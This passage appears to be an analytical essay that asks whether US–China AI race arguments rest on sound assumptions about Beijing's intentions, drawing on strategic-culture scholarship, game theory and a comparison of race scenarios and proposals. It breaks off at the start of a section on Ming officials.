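# Do AI race narratives rest on defensible assumptions about Chinese strategic intentions?

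## How the AI race argument depends on a picture of China

An AI race narrative is the claim that the United States and China are competing to reach decisive AI first, so slowing down means losing. People most often use it when someone proposes that American companies develop AI more slowly. In *How China Thinks About AI*, the journalist Derek Thompson (2026) describes the version he keeps hearing in conversations about AI safety: America must slow AI development before it builds a machine that escapes human control, but it cannot slow down unless China does, and China won't, so America cannot slow down.

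The AI race argument came up several times in September 2026. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026), who runs Anthropic, one of the leading American AI companies, called on the industry to improve its models more slowly so that work on their risks could keep up. Within days, House Speaker Mike Johnson said that America would lose its competitive edge over China under a moratorium, and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said it was important to stay ahead, according to Qi (2026) in *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict*, an article in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times. The same argument appears as a question in the title of a discussion among experts at the Brookings think tank, *Can we slow down AI without losing to China?* (2026).

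Most of the argument concerns technology and its consequences, but "China won't slow down" is a forecast of what a government will choose, and so an empirical claim about intentions. Thompson reports that very clever people in the AI industry tell him they are not China experts and then defend an American strategy that rests on this forecast. The question was still open when he wrote. AI was at the top of the agenda for a coming meeting between the American and Chinese presidents, and the headline of the Atlantic Council's *Don’t count on Trump and Xi to slow down AI* (2026) continues "Don't count them out either."

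The forecast that China will not slow down is also ambiguous. It could mean that China will not slow down alone while America speeds ahead, which is probably true but proves little, since Americans say the same of themselves. It could also mean that China would use an American pause to overtake, or that Beijing would reject a slowdown binding on both countries or agree to one and cheat. The conclusion follows only from the last of these three readings. If Beijing would accept a mutual slowdown and keep to it, America's own condition for slowing down can be met and the argument fails.

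Simple game theory shows how the race argument depends on what each government wants. Suppose each can race or slow down, and ranks the outcomes from best to worst as racing alone, both slowing down, both racing, and slowing down alone. This is the prisoner's dilemma. Racing is better for each government whatever the other does, so both race, although both would prefer that both slow down. If each government instead prefers a shared slowdown to racing alone, and the rest of the ranking stays the same, its best choice is to do whatever the other does. The obstacle to a shared slowdown is then a lack of confidence that the other side will slow down too. The two games differ only in the governments' preferences, and each side could have the same number of chips in both.

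### Prizes, powers and purposes

Much of the argument's force comes from what people think is at stake. Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is AI that does most cognitive work at least as well as people do. Superintelligence is AI far more capable than people in nearly every field. The strong form of the race narrative holds that whoever first builds superintelligence will gain a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to let one actor dominate all others. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, one of the experts Thompson interviewed, doubts a claim of this kind that he says Bessent has made about China. If America could survive coming second, the claim that it cannot slow down unless China does weakens to the claim that slowing down would do it some harm. That harm can be weighed against the danger of losing control of the AI.

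Fearing a decisive Chinese advantage requires some assumption about what China would do with it. An adversary model is the set of assumptions in an argument or scenario about a rival's aims, beliefs and likely responses. Every race narrative contains one, though it may be as short as "China won't slow down".

Outsiders can estimate a state's capabilities, or what it is able to do, by counting chips and data centres, and Thompson notes that China trails the United States badly in both. That gap shows how fast China could go, but not what it intends to do or whether it would take a deal. A government that is behind may want a pause because it is losing, or reject one because a pause would keep it behind. Intentions can also change while capabilities stay the same. The strategist Colin Gray (1999), in *Strategic culture as context*, gives the example of the Soviet Union in the mid to late 1980s,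 when Moscow's ideology changed radically and its foreign policy changed with it, although American military power underwent no comparable change.

What a rival intends depends partly on what it thinks you intend. In a security dilemma, the steps one state takes for its own safety make another feel threatened, and the other responds in kind. The response to Amodei's essay is a small example. Besides asking the industry to slow down, the essay asked Washington not to sell China powerful AI chips or chip-making equipment and to crack down on smuggling. To an American who worries that China would exploit a pause, the chip limits make the pause safer. China's commerce ministry responded with hostility, and its description of the plan gave Stan (2026) the headline *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*. The Chinese experts whom Qi quotes went further and said that the American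 camps for and against a slowdown both aim to contain China.

This reply doesn't show that China won't slow down, because the ministry was responding to a slowdown combined with an embargo. How it would respond to a slowdown without an embargo remains unknown. Americans who treat the hostile reply as proof of hostile aims, and tighten the embargo in response, deepen the dilemma.

### Strategic culture and its four generations

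Direct evidence about what Chinese leaders want is hard to come by, so many people turn to history instead, citing Sun Tzu, Confucius, the emperors, and the game of Go. The academic version is the study of strategic culture, the shared, taken-for-granted ideas about when force works and which strategies are preferable. According to *Strategic Culture and China* (Scobell 2005), the political scientist Jack Snyder raised the idea in the 1970s as a way to understand the nuclear doctrine of an adversary, the Soviet Union. If China has a strategic culture that governs what its leaders do, it might supply the forecast that the race argument needs.

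Alastair Iain Johnston, a Harvard political scientist, has done the most to turn this into a testable claim. He asked in *Cultural Realism* (1995; 2020 edition) whether premodern China had a consistent and lasting strategic culture and whether that culture influenced what China did. He later became wary of how others use the concept. In *Caveat Emptor* (2023), a lecture on the concept's merits and dangers, he sorts the research into four generations and finds problems with each, including his own.

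Scholars of the first generation, in the 1970s and 1980s, defined strategic culture as a nation's "modes of thought and action with respect to force", which gave the nation a unique set of dominant beliefs about strategy. Johnston objects to including "action" in the definition. If behaviour is part of culture, culture can never fail to explain behaviour, so no event could show the theory to be false. Such a theory also makes stereotyping easy. Scobell summarises the circular reasoning as the claim that the Chinese act a certain way because that is how Chinese people act.

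Gray belonged to that generation, and his 1999 article defends it. He admits that he and his colleagues were sometimes careless about cause and effect and "perilously tautological", but he keeps the definition. He argues that a theorist who separates culture from behaviour to measure how one affects the other is like a doctor who treats body and mind as wholly separable. In his view, Germans behave as Germans even when they fight a kind of war they would rather avoid, because Germans are the ones fighting it. He sees culture as the context that gives behaviour its meaning, and he thinks the useful question for a government is "what does the observed behaviour mean?"

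This position is reasonable, but it doesn't help anyone who wants a forecast. Gray says that behaviour has too many triggers for culture to predict it well, and that interpretation is the more modest task. In his best example, Britain had an overwhelmingly maritime strategic culture but still sent a huge army to the continent in the First World War. He writes that culture explains why the experience felt so alien to the British, but not why they chose it. An analyst in 1913 who reasoned from British naval tradition would have wrongly predicted the largest British decision of the following years.

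Second-generation writers in the 1980s treated culture as a set of widely available attitudes to violence that leaders use to legitimize force against a supposed enemy. Johnston objects that culture, understood this way, can be used to justify a leader's choice but doesn't explain it. The objection applies well beyond the 1980s, because a leader who invokes an ancient love of peace or an ancient humiliation may be justifying a decision made for other reasons.

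The third generation, from the 1990s, is Johnston's own. He took behaviour out of the definition and treated culture as a set of taken-for-granted concepts about the role and efficacy of military force. Together, these concepts rank a state's strategic options and make the top-ranked ones seem uniquely realistic. Researchers can look for such a ranking in texts and then check whether leaders acted on it. Johnston now faults this work for dealing only with grand strategy and for treating culture as an explanatory variable while neglecting it as context. The second criticism comes close to conceding Gray's point, a quarter of a century later. The two men had always disagreed less than their tone suggested. In his reply to Gray, *Strategic cultures revisited* (1999), Johnston wrote that both of them regarded strategic cultures as critical to explaining how groups think and act regarding force,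 and as more than by-products of the distribution of power.

Since the 2000s, a fourth generation of scholars has written about how a group's collective identity defines its threats and the job of its armed forces. They study small states and armed groups as well as great powers, and they allow that a strategic culture can change. Johnston finds their work too eclectic because it mixes pieces of every earlier approach. These scholars also acknowledge that a country contains several strategic subcultures, but they still write about the national one.

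Johnston keeps three questions from all this, which he calls the central paradigm of a strategic culture: how frequent conflict is in human affairs, how far disputes are zero-sum (one side's gain is the other's loss), and how well violence works. People who answer "high" to all three are at the extreme he labels hyper-militarist, and people who answer "low" to all three are at the hyper-pacifist extreme. Most real outlooks fall somewhere between. Researchers look for the answers in metaphors (Chinese writers speak of China's "peace genes"), in favourite analogies such as Munich or the century of humiliation, and in maxims that people state without argument. They also note which cause-and-effect statements never appear, since these gaps show what a group does not think to consider.

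The questions apply to Americans too. Someone who believes that the first country to build superintelligence will dominate all others already sees disputes as highly zero-sum, even before considering China. Johnston counts recognizing one's own assumptions among the main benefits of studying the subject.

### What a cultural prediction has to show

Even when a country clearly has a strategic culture, that culture may not explain its behaviour. Johnston lists other influences that can intervene, including organisations' standing procedures, domestic opposition, leaders' personalities and the adversary's moves. The culture may also change, or several may compete within one country. According to the organisers' summary of Johnston's lecture, texts and slogans can indicate whether a government leans towards militarism, but they do not perfectly predict what it will do. A claim to predict Beijing's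 behaviour on AI from Chinese tradition therefore has to meet some conditions before it deserves weight.

Anyone who bases an argument on a picture of China's intentions must state that picture in advance, in a form that events could contradict. Suppose Beijing signs an agreement to limit the training of large AI models. Someone convinced that Chinese strategy relies on deception can call the signature a ruse, and could have called a refusal proof of ambition. Someone convinced that China is benign can likewise describe almost any use of force as defensive. To make a real prediction, either person would have to name the terms Beijing will reject, or the breach that inspectors will find and roughly when.

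The prediction must also differ from what power and interest alone would lead us to expect. Johnston calls it bad analysis to assume that a factor explains an outcome without testing it against others. Michael Desch's *Culture Clash*, a review of cultural theories from the Second World War onwards, concludes that they may usefully supplement realism, which explains what states do by power and interest. This condition is the hardest to meet in the Chinese case. Any state that is behind in AI has a motive to turn down a freeze on development. If China did so while it was behind, the refusal would fit a theory of ancient Chinese ambition but would tell us almost nothing about China in particular. The same problem arises with parabellum, Johnston's name for a Chinese outlook that expects conflict, trusts force and prefers to attack when strong enough. A theory in which every state expands when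 it can would make nearly the same predictions.

Finally, the account has to show how old ideas reach the people who make decisions today. In *Secrecy and Stratagem*, a study for the Lowy Institute, Mahnken offers relevant evidence. He writes that handbooks of the People's Liberation Army routinely use battles of 4,000 years ago as object lessons, that its leaders seek guidance for modern operations in writings 2,500 years old, and that its officers give translations of the military classics to their hosts abroad. The handbooks could pass old ideas on to soldiers, but the gifts show only that officers are proud of the books. The people who would decide on an AI agreement are mostly Party leaders and technology officials, so the account would have to show that the ideas reach them too. Scobell, whose own research finds cultural influences on China's use of force, acknowledges that many studies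 of strategic culture, including his, lack proof of causation.

Gray would say that this standard is too strict for a subject as complex as culture. He may be right about interpretation, since an account that fails to predict can still help a diplomat understand a puzzling signal. But proponents of the race argument use their picture of China to rule out a policy before anyone has tried it, and a loose fit with past events is not enough to justify that. It is also not enough to justify inferring from Confucius that China can be trusted with a pause.

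### Two ways to misread a rival

Johnston credits the study of strategic culture with checking mirror imaging, the assumption that a rival thinks as we do. But he warns that it also encourages the opposite mistake, "maximum difference imaging", which assumes that the rival is as unlike us as possible. He thinks relations between the United States and China are especially prone to this mistake. Americans commonly suppose that the Chinese excel at long-term strategy and deception because of a tradition of non-linear thinking, and he cites Henry Kissinger's use of the board game *weiqi*, or Go, as an example. Chinese stereotypes portray Americans as born hegemonists and the Chinese as inherently peaceful. Mahnken found that Chinese strategists similarly contrast an expansionist Western way of war with a pacifist Chinese tradition.

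Scobell uses the term "second face" of strategic culture for the image that leaders hold of a rival's strategic culture. Leaders interpret the rival's capabilities, activities and intentions through this image, so it can do damage whether or not it is true. He also worries that scholars of Chinese strategy will persuade their readers that China is unlike any other country and can therefore be interpreted only by a small group of experts.

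Preconceptions are sometimes right. Gray thinks that some stereotyping is inescapable and can yield "judgements of tolerable accuracy". Many American soldiers entered the Second World War expecting the German army to be rigid, while the British correctly expected it to be tactically flexible. But the British had fought that army from 1914 to 1918 and again in 1940 and 1941, so their stereotype drew on recent experience of the same opponent in war. Nobody has comparable experience of negotiating limits on advanced AI with Beijing.

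People in any political camp can make either error. An American who projects his own views onto Beijing may conclude that Chinese leaders want superintelligence as much as Silicon Valley does, or that they fear losing control of it as much as Amodei does. One who exaggerates the differences may see Chinese leaders as patient deceivers or as Confucians who seek harmony. Either mistake can lead someone to favor racing or trust, so readers can't tell from that preference whether the person has avoided both mistakes.

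Johnston cautions that a society may contain more than one strategic culture, that the dominant one can change, and that it may resemble your own. In China he identifies a hyper-militarist strand with Maoist and Leninist roots, a more ordinary realpolitik that uses both force and institutions to defend sovereignty, and a liberal internationalist strand that regards development as a gain for everyone. He would drop national labels and describe the outlook of decision-makers in Beijing at a certain time instead of "Chinese strategic culture." Under this approach, "China won't slow down" becomes the claim that particular officials, holding particular beliefs in a given year, would reject or break a specific agreement.

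## What race scenarios assume about Beijing

People who say that China won't slow down are usually relying on several other claims about what its leaders want and how they would behave. Five texts published between 2024 and 2026 show what those claims are: Leopold Aschenbrenner's essay series *Situational Awareness*, a recommendation to Congress by the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, the scenario *AI 2027*, the strategy paper *Superintelligence Strategy*, and a second scenario, *AI 2040: Plan A*. Only Aschenbrenner and the commission call for a race. *AI 2027* predicts one, *Superintelligence Strategy* proposes to prevent one with threats, and *AI 2040* proposes to end one by agreement. All of them need an adversary model, and the claims in those models reduce to five assumptions:

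- The aim assumption: Beijing seeks global dominance.
- The belief assumption: China's leaders think that AGI is near and will be decisive.
- The response assumption: China will race whatever Washington does.
- The compliance assumption: China would cheat on an agreement.
- The character assumption: China's strategic traits, such as patience and deception, are old and lasting.

Any of these assumptions could be true while others are false. A government that seeks dominance but regards AI as one useful technology among many would have no reason to race for AGI. Fear could lead a government to race even if it had no wish to dominate anyone, and it might stop if the fear went away. The response assumption is therefore much stronger than the claim that China is racing. An analyst could prove that Chinese laboratories are working as fast as they can and still not know what they would do if American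 laboratories slowed down.

Writers may also have China do something in a scenario because the plot depends on it, without claiming that it is likely. This matters to anyone who treats a scenario as evidence about China.

### Aschenbrenner's China has not woken up

Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argues in *The Free World Must Prevail*, a chapter of *Situational Awareness* (2024), that superintelligence will give its owner a decisive military advantage. He compares a lead of one to three years to the American-led coalition's technological lead over Iraq in the Gulf War. The coalition destroyed the Iraqi army in a 100-hour ground war and lost 292 soldiers. He thinks China can compete by building power plants and data centres faster than the United States and by stealing American algorithms.

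He is less sure what China would do if it won. "I genuinely do not know the intentions of the CCP [Chinese Communist Party]," he writes, and he allows that it might behave responsibly and leave other countries alone. His reasons for fearing otherwise include the detention of a million Uyghurs, the crushing of Hong Kong's freedoms, mass surveillance, the threat to take Taiwan by force, and the pursuit of a China-centric world order.

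So he treats the assumed aim as a danger to insure against. That is reasonable when the stakes are high, but the argument then depends on how large the danger is, and most of his list concerns how the Party treats people it already rules. Only Taiwan and the world order bear directly on its conduct abroad, and wanting Taiwan is very different from wanting to rule everyone. He also isn't always this tentative. Inside the Machine's *Panda vs. Eagle*, a reply that favours cooperation with China, quotes his flat prediction that "the torch of liberty will not survive Xi getting AGI first."

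Aschenbrenner does not think the belief assumption is true yet. In the chapter *Lock Down the Labs*, he writes that the CCP "probably isn't fully AGI-pilled yet," meaning not yet fully convinced of AGI's importance. He calls this a saving grace, because Chinese spies are not yet making their most extreme efforts against American laboratories. He expects Beijing to become convinced as models improve dramatically every year, AI revenue soars, companies reach valuations of $10 trillion and trillion-dollar computing clusters are built.

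Aschenbrenner expects these events to alarm Beijing because he expects them to alarm Washington. This is the mirror imaging that Johnston warns about. The forecast may still be right, since governments do watch each other's weapons and industries, but it rests on no evidence about how Chinese leaders think. Aschenbrenner mentions that they might decide AI threatens the Party and smother it with regulation, but says only that he wouldn't count on it.

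Most of the developments Aschenbrenner lists as alarms would also happen in America, because he expects Western laboratories to stay well ahead by default. If Beijing starts racing because it sees American companies racing, then its behaviour depends on what America does, and the response assumption is false in its strong form. Aschenbrenner could reply that the distinction has no practical use because American companies will make these advances anyway. But people who propose a slowdown are debating whether those companies should.

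He departs from the response assumption again when he describes how the race should end. Once the United States is clearly going to win, he wants it to offer China a deal. America would stay out of China's affairs and share the peaceful benefits of superintelligence, and China would accept safety rules and limits on the technology's spread. He expects Beijing to negotiate because it will know it has lost. But he also worries that a losing China might attack or sabotage Western projects first, which is one of his reasons for the offer.

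Before that point he considers a safety treaty "fanciful". His argument is about breakout, the arms controllers' term for a sudden dash to build a forbidden weapon. The superpowers could safely cut their nuclear arsenals in the 1980s because each kept thousands of warheads, so neither could gain much by secretly building more. A world with no nuclear weapons would be less stable, because the first country to cheat by building a few would have a huge advantage. He thinks an AI treaty would be similarly unstable if a lead of only months were decisive.

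This is a version of the compliance assumption, but it applies to any signatory, including the United States. Proof that inspectors could spot a secret programme in time to respond would answer it, but proof that China usually keeps its promises would not, because the temptation would be greater than any China has faced. The chapter doesn't depend on the character assumption either. It opens with Churchill's remark that the story of the human race is war, and its warnings about China concern dictatorship rather than Chinese tradition.

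The chapter names no China specialist and no work on strategic culture. This hardly matters for the breakout argument, which is about incentives, but it does matter for the forecast that Beijing will wake up. People who study the Politburo could have helped judge whether it would draw the same conclusions from a trillion-dollar data centre as an American researcher does.

### A recommendation, a forecast and a threat

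The US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended in its 2024 report a "Manhattan Project-like program" to race to and acquire AGI. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) quotes the recommendation as an example of the view it opposes. The recommendation depends on assumptions about China's intentions that the quoted sentence leaves unstated. A country has reason to race only if someone else might get there first, so the advice assumes that China's leaders believe AGI is important, or soon will. It also assumes that Beijing is unwilling to accept mutual restraint, or unlikely to honour it, because otherwise a deal might be safer than a crash programme. Such assumptions can be wrong. The original Manhattan Project grew out of fear of a German atomic bomb, but Germany never came close to building one.

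*AI 2027*, which Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues published in 2025, had a much larger audience. Introducing a podcast interview with Kokotajlo, Rodriguez and Cox (2026) say that millions of people read it, including Vice President Vance. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum point out that Kokotajlo and his colleagues predict a race between the United States and China but do not endorse it. The story ends in human extinction or an irreversible concentration of power.

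The plot works only if China is committed enough to AGI that Americans are afraid to stop. That requires the belief assumption and at least a weak form of the response assumption. It does not require China to seek world dominance, since two governments that merely feared each other would produce the same race. The story also does not support the usual conclusion of the race argument, because a reader who accepts both its account of China and its ending has a strong reason to look for a way out of the race.

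*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, proposes a system of deterrence called mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM, in which each power stops the others from building superintelligence by threatening to disable their projects. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum describe threats escalating from covert sabotage to open cyberattacks and, as a last resort, physical strikes on data centres. They don't count the proposal as racing, because it would slow everyone down.

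MAIM can work only if China cares about survival and responds to threats, rather than racing whatever happens. It does not rely on Chinese promises, so it can work even if the compliance assumption is true. But it depends heavily on the belief assumption, because the main powers will not threaten an attack over advanced AI, or expect one, unless they already think it is extremely dangerous or decisive. If Beijing regarded AI as ordinary industrial technology, it might cross an American red line without knowing the line existed. Someone who doubts the belief assumption therefore has reason to doubt MAIM as well as the case for racing.

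### A rival that makes a deal

Kokotajlo's team, the AI Futures Project, published its second scenario, *AI 2040*, on 9 July 2026 and kept correcting it until at least 23 September, according to Timewell (2026). The team announced it as a recommendation, not a prediction. In the scenario, the United States and China agree to slow AI development, and superintelligence arrives in 2040 instead of 2030.

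In Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), Scott Alexander, who contributed some of the writing, explains how the scenario treats China. The team made America unrealistically wise but required every other country to act as it plausibly would, including by trying to thwart America when that served its interests. In the story, Beijing agrees to a deal because it shares American worries about the speed of change, social disruption and the risk of extinction, and because it is losing the race and would be better off with an enforced tie.

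Alexander describes a deal that relies on inspections rather than trust and is meant to work even if each side tries as hard as it can to cheat. *AI 2040* thus accepts, as a worst case, that China would cheat, and still recommends an agreement. So the assumption that China would cheat is not enough to justify racing. An advocate of racing also has to show that the cheating would succeed, which depends on the inspectors as well as on China.

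The scenario's assumptions about what Beijing believes are more open to criticism. According to Friedman's *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, the scenario's FAQ suggests that the CCP does not yet grasp the importance of AGI but will once the stakes become evident. Friedman objects that this treats disagreement as ignorance. Chinese leaders might understand the danger and still prefer weaker AI under their own control to stronger AI in an international system that exposed their research and limited the Party's power. The same objection applies to Aschenbrenner, who also expects Beijing to recognize AGI's importance but thinks it will then race, whereas Kokotajlo's team thinks it will negotiate.

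What Beijing would accept is also disputed. In *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reports one commentator's view that China might accept equality with America in AI but never a deal that made American superiority permanent. Another expects China to refuse to stay behind and America to insist on staying ahead. If they are right, the two countries could both prefer a shared slowdown to a race and still fail to agree on one, because they would disagree about who leads during it. This objection is even more damaging to Aschenbrenner's plan, in which Washington waits to negotiate until China has lost.

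Kokotajlo has since changed the order of the steps he recommends. In an interview recorded in late July 2026 and introduced by Rodriguez and Cox, he says the United States should regulate its own companies first and then invite China to match it. He reasons that Chinese progress largely piggybacks on American progress, so slowing America also slows China. He therefore addresses the assumption about how China would respond with a claim about its capabilities. Even if China wanted to race, it would have trouble doing so while it depended on American progress.

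That answer holds only while Chinese laboratories are behind. If the American frontier slowed, they could catch up and would then have to choose whether to go further on their own, so China's intentions would matter again. Kokotajlo's proposal allows time to negotiate, but it depends on the negotiation succeeding, which his team does not expect. The interview's introduction puts the chance of Plan A or something like it at 5–20 percent, while Friedman reports individual estimates of 3–15 percent.

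The table compares the assumptions that the arguments depend on. "Needed" means that the argument or plot fails without the assumption, whether or not the writers assert it.

| Text | Aim | Belief | Response | Compliance | Character |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Situational Awareness* | Feared, not asserted as known | Expected later | Expects a race, then a deal once China is losing | Asserted of any state | Not needed |
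| Commission's recommendation | Not needed | Needed, now or soon | Needed if China would keep a deal | Needed if China would sign a deal | Not needed |
| *AI 2027* | Not needed | Needed by the plot | Weak form needed by the plot | Not needed | Not needed |
| *Superintelligence Strategy* | Not needed | Needed | Must be false | Not needed | Not needed |
| *AI 2040* | Not needed | Expected later | Must be false | Allowed for as a worst case | Not needed |

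All five arguments depend on the belief assumption, at least as a forecast, but none of them needs the character assumption. That assumption appears in the wider debate, where people cite ancient stratagems or a civilisation that thinks in centuries to explain why China would reject or break a deal. If that history were wrong, the five arguments would be unaffected, but anyone who is confident in the response or compliance assumption because of it would need another reason.

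### If China is not racing

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum define a country as racing when the goal of reaching AGI before others drives most of its AI development. They identify four premises behind the case for racing: AGI is technically feasible soon; a country that controls AGI while its competitors do not gains a decisive strategic advantage; national security and prosperity depend on who gets that advantage; and some other actor is already racing or is likely to.

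Sources disagree about whether China is racing now. Chan (2026) told a House committee that AGI is not the goal of Chinese policymakers, while Johnson (2025) describes it as an explicit goal of Party-state planning. If Chan is right, the premises about feasibility and decisive advantage would not be affected, because they concern the technology. Nor would the premise about national security, since an unfriendly state with that much power would be dangerous however it got it. Only the premise about a racing rival would be weaker, and only partly, because China might still be likely to start racing.

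Aschenbrenner's case relies on the possibility that Beijing could become interested in superintelligence later. Evidence that it is currently more interested in factory robots fits his description of a China that hasn't woken up. To refute him, a critic would have to show that Beijing will stay uninterested in superintelligence, or that American choices will help decide whether it does.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that American choices matter. They write that a country that races may convince its rival that racing is the only protection against domination, and so bring about the race it feared. To support this, they score the four possible outcomes. In the prisoner's dilemma that they attribute to advocates of racing, a country scores 4 for racing alone, 3 if both hold back, 2 if both race and 0 for holding back alone. They lower the score for a two-sided race from 2 to 1 because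 it makes catastrophe more likely, and the score for racing alone from 4 to 3 because they doubt that getting ahead would bring complete domination.

They conclude that racing is no longer the dominant strategy, but this is true only of strict dominance. Under the new scores, a country never does worse by racing than by holding back. If its rival holds back, it gets 3 whether or not it races. If its rival races, it gets 1 by racing and 0 by holding back. A government that regarded China's behaviour as fixed and saw any chance that China would race would therefore still do better to race.

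The result changes if American restraint can influence China. If China is certain to race when America does, America gets 1 by racing under the revised scores. If America holds back, it gets 3 when China follows and 0 when China doesn't, so holding back is better on average whenever the chance that China follows is above one in three. With the original prisoner's dilemma scores, the chance has to be above two in three. These thresholds are illustrations, because Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum intend their numbers to show only the order of the outcomes. But under the response assumption the chance is zero, which makes racing the better choice with both sets of scores.

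The same calculation shows that the argument against racing is weakest on whether China would follow. It needs some positive reason to think so, and the fact that China isn't racing now is only part of one, because a government could be uninterested in both a race and foreign inspectors. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum leave open what America should do if China were certain to race whatever America did. They reply that no country is certain to race, and that America could use deterrence and enforceable agreements to make racing less likely.

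### Who promotes the race narrative

American technology companies have done much to spread the picture of China as a rival in a race. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, Coleman Snell, Shakeel Hashim and a journalist traced how the industry used this picture to seek policies it wanted. The journalist sets out much of this research in Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*.

In 2017, China's government announced that it aimed to be a world leader in AI by 2030. That year, according to a New Yorker report cited in the article, Sam Altman of OpenAI told American intelligence officials that China had launched an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that his company needed billions in government money to keep up. One official later concluded that this was a sales pitch. In 2018, Mark Zuckerberg testified to the Senate after a scandal over Facebook's handling of personal data. He warned that restricting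 American innovation in areas such as facial recognition would let Chinese competitors get ahead.

The pattern continued as AI improved. A website funded by the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz told Californians that a 2024 bill requiring safety tests would "let China take the lead on AI." OpenAI mentioned China more than 30 times in its comments on the Trump administration's AI plan and invoked it in every proposal, including one to loosen copyright limits on training data. Aschenbrenner started an investment fund soon after publishing *Situational Awareness*. The fund now reportedly manages over $1.5 billion and invests mainly in energy companies, chips and data centres.

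Transformer gives examples of companies that drew opposite conclusions from the same race. Anthropic wanted tighter limits on selling advanced chips to China so that America would stay ahead. Nvidia, which sells the chips, said that America "wins" by sharing its technology with the world. Both positions may be sincere, but they cannot both follow from the race alone. Each company also needed claims about how China would respond to being cut off, and settled on ones that suited its business.

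This history shows that many people who promote the narrative gain from it, though the article concedes that some of them are true believers with legitimate concerns. It does not show that the narrative is false, since people can profit from a warning that is true. A speaker's interest is a reason to give little weight to his word alone, because he might have said the same thing whatever the facts were, but it does not weaken evidence that others can check. Aschenbrenner's argument about breakout, for example, is no weaker because he opened a fund.

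Almost everyone in this debate also has a stake in it, so excluding interested parties would leave almost nobody to listen to. Nvidia gains if Washington thinks selling to China is safe, and the Chinese government benefits when foreigners believe its aims are peaceful. Transformer discloses that its main funder, formerly called Open Philanthropy, has close links with Anthropic and funded two of the research organisations that appear in its history.

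Statements that go against a speaker's interest deserve more weight, but they are rare, and the speaker usually still has something to gain. Anthropic's *2028* (May 2026) called it essential that America and its allies stay ahead of the CCP. Four months later Amodei proposed a slowdown that could cost Anthropic money, but he attached chip limits that would also hold back its Chinese competitors. In January 2025 Wang, then chief executive of Scale AI, which sells AI services to the Pentagon, bought a full-page newspaper advertisement telling the new president that America must win the AI war. He also co-authored *Superintelligence Strategy* that year, which proposes that nobody should win it.

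Some people now repeat the narrative even though they dislike it. Richard Ngo, who helped critique drafts of *AI 2040*, challenged the scenario's emphasis on a race with China. Zvi writes that he has always hated the race framing, but he defended including it because people in Washington think and talk that way and most readers would dismiss a version without it. Writers can therefore describe a race because their audience already believes in one, so the number of people who describe one is poor evidence of what Beijing intends.

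## Evidence from classical Chinese military texts

People who believe that China has an ancient and lasting strategic character often cite classical texts. *Wei Qi or Won't Xi* (Dickey, 2017) describes a growing fashion in online journals and American military academies for explaining Chinese strategy through Sun Tzu's *Art of War*, the board game Go and a few classical terms. *Realpolitik with Chinese Characteristics* (Ford, 2016) reports that Chinese officials and scholars quote the same classics selectively to argue that their tradition disdains naked force.

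Johnston's *Cultural Realism* (1995) is the most careful attempt to find out what the classics contain. Most scholars agreed that traditional Chinese thought was uniquely antimilitarist, and Johnston asked how that could be true when the Chinese state had used violence so often.

### How Johnston read the seven classics

Johnston studied the Seven Military Classics, a collection that dates from 1083 and became the basis of China's military examinations. Sun Tzu's *The Art of War* is the best known of the seven. The others are the *Wuzi*, the *Wei Liaozi*, the *Methods of the Sima*, Tai Gong's *Six Secret Teachings*, the *Three Strategies of Huang Shigong*, and a dialogue between a Tang emperor and his general. Some of these works are about 2,500 years old. Because Johnston used the whole collection, he couldn't just pick convenient lines out of Sun Tzu. He also exposed his theory to a test,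 since he would have had to conclude that the books contained no single strategic culture if they had ranked strategies differently from one another.

He used two methods to find the ranking. In cognitive mapping, a researcher records each statement that links an action to a result, such as a claim that attacking an unprepared enemy brings victory, then joins the links into a diagram to see which actions lead to state security. In symbolic analysis, the researcher studies vocabulary, including analogies, idioms and the words for what a ruler may legitimately do to an enemy. An author who mostly writes of punishing enemies has a different outlook from one who mostly writes of winning them over.

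Johnston sorted the possible strategies into three groups. Accommodation includes diplomacy, trade and peace treaties. Defence means holding a line with walls and garrisons, and offence means attacking to destroy the enemy or his ability to fight. Someone with a Confucian-Mencian outlook ranks accommodation first and offence last, while someone with a parabellum outlook, named after the Latin maxim "if you want peace, prepare for war", reverses the order.

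Johnston found that the parabellum ranking prevailed in the classics. On his reading, the classics present conflict as a constant part of dealings between states, enemies as threats that a ruler could not win over, and violence as an effective remedy. He found that their idea of righteous war loosened restraints on violence, even though it allowed war only against rulers who bullied weaker states, killed their own people or rebelled against the proper order. Once a war was considered righteous, the enemy was a threat to the moral order, so destroying him was necessary and almost any method was acceptable.

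The preference for offence came with a condition, *quan bian*, or absolute flexibility. Under this principle, a ruler should attack when the balance of strength favours him, and otherwise defend himself or make terms until it does. A parabellum state therefore behaves much like a peaceful one while it is weak, and an observer would have trouble telling them apart.

The classics also contain plenty of Confucian-Mencian language about benevolence, virtue and force as an inauspicious last resort. Johnston thinks this language is mostly symbolic, for several reasons. With one exception, the texts contain little about how a government would apply these ideas. Some of them place victories won by virtue in a golden age of sage kings, which suggests that practicing generals should not expect such victories. In the cognitive maps, benevolent acts are at most indirectly connected to defeating the enemy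 or protecting the state.

The indirect connection between good government and victory deserves more credit than Johnston gives it. Stevens (2026) points out in *Sunzi, the Military Classics, and the Chinese way of war by punishment* that most of the classics tie the two together through morale. The *Wuzi*, for example, advises a ruler to bring his people into harmony before he attempts anything great. But this doesn't make the classics peaceful, because they present good government partly as a source of soldiers who will fight.

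Scobell disagrees with Johnston more directly. He thinks both outlooks influence Chinese leaders and together produce what he calls a "Cult of Defense". Leaders view the world in terms of power but sincerely believe that their own tradition is peaceful, so they regard almost any force they use as defensive. If he is right, the Confucian language does have a real effect, which is to make force easier to use.

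### What Ming officials advised

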